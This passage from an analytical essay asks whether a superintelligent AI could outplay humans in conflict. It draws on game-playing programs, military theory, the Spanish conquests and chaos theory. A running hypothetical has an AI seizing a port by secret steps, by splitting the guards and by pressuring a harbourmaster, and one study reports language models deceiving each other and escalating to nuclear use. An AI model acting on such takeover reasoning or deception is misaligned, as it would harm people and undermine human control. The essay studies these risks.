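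The weaker player therefore still usually loses when information is hidden, but he does seem to have a better chance than in chess. Ataraxos scored 85 per cent against the best human and Obscuro 80 per cent, which correspond to leads of about 300 and 240 Elo points. The rating titotal used for Stockfish is over 600 points above Carlsen's, so Carlsen should expect less than one point in 40 games. Sokota and colleagues explain that playing Stratego well requires so much randomness that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. Some of the difference may also be because these programs are new, while developers have been improving chess engines for decades.

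### Acting in real time

Chess players take turns, while armies and companies can act at any time. StarCraft II is closer to war and business because its players all act at once, direct hundreds of units and can't see most of what the enemy is doing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league, Grandmaster, in 2019. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that after each version had played for up to 200 years of game time, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players, so about 1 in 500 were still as good or better. It reached that level only when it started from recordings of human games.

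A computer can issue orders much faster than a person using a mouse, so DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, one of DeepMind's researchers says the program could never take more than 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. According to *StarCraft II* (2017), people typically make between 30 and 300 a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 for short periods. Many human actions are wasted repetitions, however, so the numbers aren't quite comparable. A former semi-professional player argues in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that the whole debate about speed is misguided, because being good at StarCraft means working out quickly what to do.

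The limit makes sense for testing whether AlphaStar had better strategic ideas than its opponents. But it makes AlphaStar a poor guide to how a machine would do in a real conflict, where nobody could impose such a limit on an enemy.

Generals.io, a simpler online war game, largely avoids the problem because each side gets only one move every half-second. Players see only the squares next to their own territory, but a public scoreboard lists each side's total land and troops. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four chips, without any human games. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months. The game also has team and free-for-all versions, but the program learnt to play only one against one.

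### Luck, friction and rehearsal

In *On War*, written in the early nineteenth century, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought war was more like a game of cards than like mathematics. He knew of no other human activity so constantly exposed to chance. Each commander fully knows only his own position and has to judge the enemy's from uncertain reports. Clausewitz thought this usually slows a war down, because people tend to overestimate their opponents and wait.

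Clausewitz used the word friction for the many small difficulties that separate a real war from a war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." Fog keeps a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can delay the rest. A plan that requires everything to go right will therefore usually fail, however clever it is.

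Whether luck helps the weaker side depends on the kind of contest. Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning each of 101 separate encounters and needs to win most of them. Luck nearly averages out, and the AI succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. If it instead needs ten steps to work in a row, each with a 90 per cent chance, and a single failure exposes it, it succeeds only 35 per cent of the time, although its odds at each step are better. An AI competing with the port for customers over several years would be in the first situation, and one trying to seize the port secretly would be in something like the second. A more intelligent AI would look for plans of the first kind, or for ones in which it could fail a step without anyone noticing.

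Clausewitz also thought that theory could not teach anyone to deal with friction. He compared theorists without experience of war to a swimming teacher who demonstrates the strokes on dry land. Game-playing programs get their experience from simulators, and Straka and colleagues built one that can run more than 40 million turns of Generals.io a second. They checked it by replaying 10,000 real games, and every square matched the original on every turn. Nobody could check a simulator of a port and its staff so thoroughly. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. An AI could rehearse parts of a plan, such as breaking into a copy of the port's software, but it would have to guess how the harbourmaster would react to the real attempt.

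Other features of war can help a defender. Clausewitz argued that defence is a stronger form of fighting than attack, though he was writing before long-range weapons. He also noted that a country can't use all its strength at once. Its fortresses, population and allies contribute later, and allies may join to restore the balance of power. Defeat is rarely final either, because the defeated state may see it as a temporary setback. An AI that took the port by surprise might then have to defend it against a government that had barely begun to respond. These features would be of little help if the first defeat left people unable to respond at all.

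### Conflicts with shared interests

Unlike chess players, the two sides in most real conflicts could make a deal that leaves both better off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) treated pure conflict, where the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that might arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. Two drivers who meet at a junction disagree about who should go first, but neither wants a crash. Schelling argued that most conflicts are like this, and so are a kind of bargaining.

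Intelligence isn't always an advantage in bargaining. One of Schelling's examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000 without needing any skill at persuasion, because he has removed his own ability to give way.

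An institution can do the same. Schelling mentions that England once severely punished people who paid off the pirates raiding its coast. The law looks cruel to the victims, but it gives pirates less reason to threaten them, because they can't pay. If a statute barred the port authority from handing over control under any circumstances, a brilliant negotiator would gain little by threatening or charming the harbourmaster.

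A clever opponent could undo such commitments. The seller in Schelling's example could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, and an AI could lobby the legislature to change the statute. An AI could also make its own commitments. If it could prove to the port authority that its software would carry out a threat automatically, the authority would face an opponent that couldn't back down.

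The size of the demand matters too. Clausewitz expected an enemy to resist less when asked to sacrifice less. An AI that asked only to manage the port's bookings might meet no resistance, and could ask for something else the next year.

Negotiation between several parties is harder to test than the skills used in poker or Stratego, but the board game Diplomacy comes fairly close to it. Seven players talk privately, make promises and then write secret orders that may break them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which could negotiate in ordinary English, played 40 games in an online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that an earlier program had already reached superhuman play in versions of Diplomacy without communication. Cicero was very good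 at the full game, but its results don't show that it was better than the best people. Its games were also quick and anonymous, so a broken promise did little lasting harm to a player's reputation, whereas in business people would remember one for years.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Unlike programs such as DeepNash, which contain no information about anything outside their game, language models are trained on a great deal of writing about war and diplomacy. Researchers have begun to put them in charge of imaginary countries. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

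On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate friction, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's nuclear action with a more extreme one and told only that model that the escalation was an accident.

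In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident had made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme.

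The models also deceived each other without being told to. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. At higher levels of escalation, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

Good predictions didn't guarantee success. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models and had the smallest forecasting errors in those games, but it won only two of six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight games with a deadline. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had modelled GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour well, but GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it was close to losing. A much more intelligent AI might anticipate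 such a change, but it could also face desperate people.

Payne's rules probably encouraged some of the aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. This removes most of the shared interest that Schelling considered central to nuclear strategy. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change in behaviour. The sample of 21 games is also small.

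No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the models would have outwitted human leaders, or whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

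### An AI shopkeeper

Business contests last longer than most games, and mistakes cost real money. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it passed up the profit.

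Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, had already tested models on a simulated vending-machine business lasting several months. The best model turned $500 into an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but in its worst run it ended with less than $500. The models sometimes misread a late delivery and never recovered, whereas a human owner can survive a bad week and learn from it.

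Later models are far better at long tasks than the ones in these two tests, so the losses are weak evidence of what an AI could do now. The office shop's customers worked for the company that had made the model, and some of them enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. Neither test included a competitor trying to put the AI out of business, so the shop's profit or loss can't show whether the AI would win a price war.

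### What a win at a game can show

Nearly all these games start with evenly matched sides. Each Stratego player has 40 pieces, and every Generals.io player starts with a base and has at least one neutral castle nearby to capture. The results therefore suggest that an AI should be the favourite against human opponents who start with similar resources, in a contest the AI has been able to practise, even when both sides can hide things and bluff. The evidence is weaker for contests with many parties, and weaker still for a contest that happens only once.

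The results don't show whether an AI that wanted the port would start from a comparable position. That depends on who controls the cranes, the money and the guards when the conflict begins, not on skill at Stratego. Earlier events may also affect that position. In Generals.io, captured land produces more troops, so a small early lead can soon become a large one. An AI that people had already trusted with the port's accounts might begin with such a lead.

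## Numbers, skill and surprise in human conflicts

Unlike most games, wars seldom start with the two sides evenly matched. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how much better a small force has to be to beat a larger one. Researchers have since compared these equations with real battles. In a few historical conquests, the winning force was so small that the equations would have predicted its defeat.

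### Lanchester's laws

Suppose an AI sends 10 armed robots against a port's 100 guards. Each robot disables *k* guards in the time a guard takes to disable one robot.

If ten robots meet 100 guards in a narrow gateway where one robot faces one guard at a time, and the robots disable *k* guards for each robot they lose, then ten robots can disable 10*k* guards. The sides are even when *k* is 10. This is Lanchester's linear law, which he meant for hand-to-hand fighting.

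On an open quay, where everyone can shoot at everyone else, the guards' numbers count twice. The robots face ten times as much fire as an equal force could direct at them, and they have ten times as many opponents to disable. If each guard disables *r* robots a minute, then at the start:

- 100 guards disable 100*r* robots a minute. As a fraction of the ten robots, that is 10*r*.
- 10 robots disable 10*kr* guards a minute. As a fraction of the hundred guards, that is *kr*/10.
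- The sides are even when these fractions are equal, which makes *k* equal to 100.

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per fighter multiplied by the square of its numbers. MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models* that the difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts stronger wins.

The square law also shows why commanders try to fight an enemy one part at a time. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many soldiers, and the other army's soldiers are three times as effective. The larger army wins, because the square of two is more than three. But if the smaller army can fight each half of the larger one in turn, it wins with 58 per cent of its soldiers left.

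The same calculation applies to the port. If the robots can fight the guards in ten separate groups of ten, each robot needs to be only 10 times as effective as a guard, even on the open quay. If they can fight the guards one at a time, each robot needs to be only as effective as a guard. A clever attacker might therefore gain more from choosing when and where to fight than from better weapons, provided it knew where the guards were and could move without raising the alarm.

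MacKay adds that a few very effective fighters facing a crowd may fight under the linear law even in the open, because they never lack targets while most of the crowd can't engage them. This holds only in the early stages, and the crowd may still win.

### How well the laws fit

The American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 is the best-known success for the square law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a re-analysis of the battle from a naval officer's thesis (Stymfal, 2022). It measured fit with R², which equals 1 when a formula reproduces the data perfectly. The square law scored 0.99 and the linear law 0.90, so even this battle doesn't separate the two very sharply. Stymfal notes that analysts have used the square law as their default for large modern battles since a 1954 study of Iwo Jima, and that it may work best when forces are concentrated.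 On Iwo Jima, the Japanese defenders were on a small island and could neither retreat nor bring in fresh troops.

The laws fit larger battles badly. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concludes that neither law matches the data from the German offensive in Belgium in the winter of 1944–45. For Kursk, the 1943 battle between German and Soviet forces, Liang and colleagues report that the basic laws are inadequate and that each side's effectiveness seemed to change during the battle. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles databases of past battles, says the equations failed for both battles.

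Some researchers have estimated the power to which numbers are raised from battle data, instead of fixing it at one or two. MacKay reports an analysis of a range of battles that implies a power of 0.7. An army outnumbered ten to one would then need to be only five times as effective. But the best-fitting power varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks the formula is of little use for predicting any particular one.

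### How armies use their forces

Clausewitz thought that in the Europe of his day, where armies had similar weapons and training, even the most talented general would struggle to beat an enemy twice his strength. The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied wars since 1900 for his book *Military Power* (2004) and found that which side had the larger army, population or economy predicted the winner only a little better than a coin toss.

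Biddle attributes much of the difference to how armies use what they have. Modern weapons kill anyone who stands in the open, so an army has to spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover, and hold reserves well behind the front. He calls this the modern system. In spring 1918, German troops using these methods broke through British lines on the Western Front with only a slight advantage in numbers, although attacks with much larger advantages had failed earlier in the war. In Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with heavy bombers and far more tanks than the Germans had. They lost several hundred tanks and didn't break through, because the German defences were deep and the British tanks advanced with too little infantry.

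Technology still matters in this account, but mostly against opponents who make mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than one in 3,000 soldiers on the American-led side died. Biddle examined a simulation of one of that war's tank battles. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their advanced equipment. Similarly, when the chess engine Leela plays with a handicap, it does best against opponents who are short of time and make mistakes.

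Biddle's theory covers conventional land battles between organised armies, and he examined only three cases in detail. Databases of wars record troop numbers and spending but rarely record who used cover well, so his wider statistical tests depend on indirect measures. Analysts also risk inferring from an army's victory that it used its forces well.

The methods of the modern system have been public for a century, yet many armies still can't carry them out. They take years of training and require generals to trust junior officers to act alone, which some governments are afraid to allow. A port authority's guards could have the right manual and still bunch together when the shooting starts. An AI running many copies of itself would avoid much of this difficulty, since each copy would have the same training and the AI would not need to fear a coup by its subordinates.

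### When the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft, another political scientist, examined about 200 wars fought since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of them. Its share of victories rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 55 per cent in the second half of the twentieth.

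Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side won 24 per cent of the time when both sides used the same kind and 63 per cent when they used different kinds. Guerrillas who refuse battle against a conventional army can make the war last until the stronger side gives up.

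Later researchers have offered other explanations. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies and attributed the stronger side's decline largely to mechanisation. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their supplies with them have less contact with local people, so they find it harder to learn who the insurgents are. Patricia Sullivan (2007) found that powerful states do worse when their aim requires the other side's cooperation than when they can achieve it by force alone. For example, an army can capture a port more easily than it can make the dockers work. The effect of strategy is also hard to measure, because a weak group may turn to guerrilla warfare only where mountains or friendly villages already favour it.

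Even if the figure of 30 per cent is right, it is weak evidence of an AI's chances, because many of the stronger sides were foreign powers that could lose the war, go home and carry on much as before. People fighting an AI for control of their own society would have nowhere to withdraw to, so they would be much less likely to give up. The figure is still evidence that an AI could become dangerous before it had more power than everyone else combined.

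### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and he overthrew the Aztec empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the conquistadors as a case where modest advantages in science, technology and planning led to dominance, even though both sides had much the same brains.

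Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made the fuller argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured a series of ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', "but not that much better".

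Cortés, however, defeated the Aztecs with a mostly local army, not with 500 men. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, but in 1520 the city's people drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. When he returned in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule. A written comment on a later talk, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, puts the local share of the army at 98 per cent. In the talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies who help to win the next. A small force can succeed by becoming the leader that everyone expects the others to follow.

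These allies had their own aims. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall describes local peoples who sought the Spaniards' help against their neighbours. Restall thinks the conquest would have failed without disease and this disunity, and he ranks weapons third in importance. Among the weapons, he thinks steel swords mattered most because guns and horses were few.

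The main dispute is over how much disease mattered. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo's post, argued that Old World diseases decided the outcome. He pointed out that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo initially added a caveat that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories. He noted that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and argued that even a 90 per cent fall in the local population would have left the Spaniards enormously outnumbered.

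That argument treats power as proportional to population, but an epidemic can do damage out of proportion to its death toll. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war. On the other hand, most of the population decline of around 90 per cent happened over the following century. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 in Mexico also killed many of Cortés's allies, and it began after he had seized Moctezuma and ruled through him for months.

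The historian Camilla Townsend gives technology more weight than Restall does. In her 2003 article *Burying the White Gods*, she argues that the people of Mexico recognised the Spaniards' technical advantage at the time, and that it came from the Old World having begun farming thousands of years earlier. Ships were one example of this advantage, since Tenochtitlán stood on an island in a lake and 13 Spanish-built boats with cannons helped to cut it off. Metal armour may have mattered less than people assume. Kokotajlo reports that many Spaniards exchanged theirs for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

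Nobody can sensibly divide the credit for these conquests into percentages, because the causes depended on one another. Tlaxcala, Cortés's main ally, had resisted the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them, so the Spaniards added something it lacked. But the Spaniards lost Tenochtitlán in 1520, when they had too few allies. In Peru the allies came later. Surprise, horses and steel won the first encounter, and control of the captured emperor then gave Pizarro time to find allies in a country already divided by civil war.

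### Intelligence or experience

Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had found 500 local warriors, trained them to use his equipment expertly and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thinks they would have lacked the Spaniards' cunning, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. The Inca emperor Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro without knowing that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage.

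On this account, the conquests are evidence about knowledge, tools and timing, and only indirectly about intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that if such large differences in power arose between equally intelligent groups, a more intelligent opponent should worry people even more. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that intelligence can provide the advantages that experience gave the Spaniards. Kokotajlo makes the same assumption, but qualifies it with "perhaps". The conquests can't test this assumption because neither side was more intelligent.

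An advantage in knowledge also tends to shrink as the other side learns. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake the capital. In Chile, a young Mapuche man named Lautaro learnt how Spanish cavalry fought while a servant of the governor, Pedro de Valdivia. He escaped, taught his people how to defeat it, and in 1553 led the attack in which Valdivia died. The Mapuche stayed independent for more than three centuries. A port authority could also learn a trick from an AI that had used it once, but it couldn't learn to think as fast as the AI.

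The famous cases are also the successful ones. Kokotajlo replies that he didn't cherry-pick them, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He guesses that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions there found little and starved. Afonso failed to take the port of Aden in 1513, and the Portuguese never captured it. Cortés himself came close to losing everything several times, so his victory shows that such a conquest was possible, but not that it was likely.

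### Swedish chief executives

Studies of leaders provide a different kind of evidence, because they can compare people of different measured intelligence within one society. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took army tests at 18 or 19. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results to the men's later occupations. The first score came from a written reasoning test, much like an IQ test. Only men with at least a middling score on that test received a second score, which came from a psychologist's interview about qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability.

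The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average was above the average for Swedish men. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The figures are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.70 | 0.75 | 802 |
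| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 staff | 0.35 | 0.45 | 676 |
| Doctors | 1.20 | 0.70 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.90 | 0.70 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 1.00 | 0.35 | 530 |

Barak and Edelman use the cognitive scores to support their view that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with work that others can check. Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors, so if the cleverest people made much better leaders, one would expect firms to compete for them. They add that leaders who succeed in one organisation often fail in a seemingly similar one, whereas a strong chess player plays well against any opponent.

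Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied the same army tests in *Are CEOs born leaders?* and found further supporting evidence. The typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and the interview score predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive score. Cognitive ability, interview score and height together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received, and even less of the differences in how chief executives ran their firms.

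But who gets a job is poor evidence of how much intelligence would help someone do it. Boards look for several qualities, so a candidate who is exceptionally good with people can get the job with a lower test score. For every head of a large company, Adams and colleagues found more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of traits than the typical head but didn't become one during the seven years of the study. Some may not have wanted the job. Knüpfer told Science Norway, in *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, that many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money.

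The differences are also small. The gap between doctors and heads of large firms is 0.35 standard deviations, or about five IQ points. The test gave its top mark to the best 4 per cent, so it couldn't distinguish a very able man from a genius. An AI far beyond the human range would differ from both groups by much more than they differ from each other, and the data don't extend that far. A superintelligence would also be better than people at most of what the psychologists tried to assess, so it needn't have the social weaknesses of a clever economist.

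Within business, the scores suggest that intelligence has some value to leaders. Heads of firms with at least 250 staff scored half a standard deviation higher than heads of firms with 10 to 24. We would expect this gap if owners were willing to pay for intelligence, because a good decision is worth more in a large firm. It could also mean that clever people are better at winning promotion, whether or not they then help the firm.

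## How far ahead any mind can predict

Intelligence may help leaders less than it helps chess players because nobody can foresee much of what will happen to a company or a country. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could analyse all of this. "Nothing would be uncertain" to this intellect, and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

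Heninger and Johnson reply to Laplace with chaos theory, which studies systems like the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. Laplace may have been right that an exact description of the present would give an exact prediction, but in a chaotic system a nearly exact description gives a nearly exact prediction only for a while. Every real description is inexact, because instruments have limited precision, computers round numbers, heat jostles atoms at random, and quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know both a particle's position and its speed.

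### The horizon formula

Suppose a measurement of the present contains an error *δ*, which grows exponentially at a rate *λ*. After a time *t* the error is *δ*e<sup>*λt*</sup>. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some larger size *Δ*. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon *T*:

*T* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, equals 0.693 divided by the time an error takes to double.

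Suppose a port's wind forecast starts with an error of 0.1 metres a second, the error doubles every two days, and crane drivers can't use the forecast once the error reaches 3.2 metres a second.

- *λ* = 0.693 ÷ 2 = 0.347 a day.
- *Δ*/*δ* = 3.2 ÷ 0.1 = 32, and ln 32 = 3.47.
- *T* = 3.47 ÷ 0.347 = 10 days.

With instruments a thousand times more precise, *Δ*/*δ* is 32,000 and the horizon is about 30 days. The improvement adds 20 days because an error grows a thousandfold in ten doublings of two days each. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. An AI could reduce *δ* by drawing better conclusions from the same instruments, but this would not change *λ*, which is a property of the atmosphere.

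How far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system depends on how quickly errors double, which varies enormously between systems. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in them take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. If errors doubled every second, an error the width of an atom would reach a metre in about half a minute, after about 33 doublings.

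### Lorenz's finite horizon

The formula sets no final limit on how far ahead we can predict, since measuring a thousand times more precisely would in principle add another 20 days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have such a limit. It contains motions of many sizes, from storms a thousand kilometres across to gusts around a single crane, and the small motions change much faster than the large ones. Errors about the gusts soon spoil the forecast of the thunderclouds, which then spoils the forecast of the storms.

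The forecast horizon could be finite even if a forecaster measured ever smaller motions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster who measures only the large storms can predict the weather five days ahead. Measuring the thunderclouds as well adds two and a half days, the next smaller scale adds a day and a quarter, and each further scale adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches ten days but never passes it.

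The real atmosphere is usually said to be predictable about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes too important for its estimate to be reliable. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

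### What AI weather models have changed

AI models trained on about 40 years of past weather now beat the best physics-based simulations on many common measures, for forecasts of up to two weeks. Few people expected this. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that such forecasts would need 10<sup>30</sup> years of weather data. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day closely resembling today. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate was easy to mistake for a limit on all forecasting from data, although it applied only to that one method.

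AI models can still forecast the weather only so far ahead. By the usual test, forecasts from a model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stayed useful for 9.1 days, and those from the best version of Pangu-Weather, a well-known AI model, for 9.3.

These models seem to forecast well partly because they do not reproduce the effect that Lorenz described. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting conditions, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but much more slowly in the AI models. They attribute the slower growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. To test this, they used a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. An AI trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of an AI trained on the full data.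 The first AI had learnt the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them.

A superintelligence would therefore forecast the weather better by leaving out most of the detail, so it might be nothing like Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows the position of every particle.

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent for every forecast. In 61 cases they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, and it remained useful for 27.5 days.

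These were forecasts of past weather, and nobody knows how to find the right changes to the starting conditions without first seeing the outcome. Some of the changes also made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same changed starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on that day.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found that adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting conditions gave about the same improvement, so the improvement alone can't show which was the source of the error. They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. This suggests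 that some of the original error was in the starting conditions, though a third model that had played no part in choosing the changes would be a better test.

Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly. If so, Lorenz's argument matters less than people thought. They point out that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not a simulated one. But small errors don't grow rapidly in GraphCast, so its success can't show that they grow slowly in the real atmosphere. The two-week limit now looks less certain, at least for large weather systems. Even if the true limit is a month or more, an AI planning to seize the port under cover of a storm next spring couldn't predict the storm's date.

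### Predicting people

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument from the air to the brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect a person's decisions, or whether something more stable at an intermediate scale prevents this. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would respond to what it said, and would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them.

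They concede that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But the statistics may themselves change unpredictably, or a system may settle into one of several quite different kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts.

Manipulation mostly relies on the predictable part of human behaviour. A fraudster who sends a million emails can be fairly sure that somebody will answer, without knowing who. An AI that couldn't predict the harbourmaster's mood next Tuesday could still work out that he was worried about his pension, and if Tuesday's conversation went badly, it could try again on Wednesday. Chaos in the brain gives better protection against a plan that needs a particular person to do a specific thing at the right moment.

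### Forecasting political and economic events

Nobody has equations for politics, so researchers can't calculate how far ahead elections or wars can be predicted, but they can compare forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half of each round's 500 questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. The other half come from databases and cover things like whether a share price will rise.

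ForecastBench starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04. ForecastBench then adjusts the scores for difficulty and converts them to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

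In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected this for November. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions it scored 76.6 in August, against 75.6 for the superforecasters.

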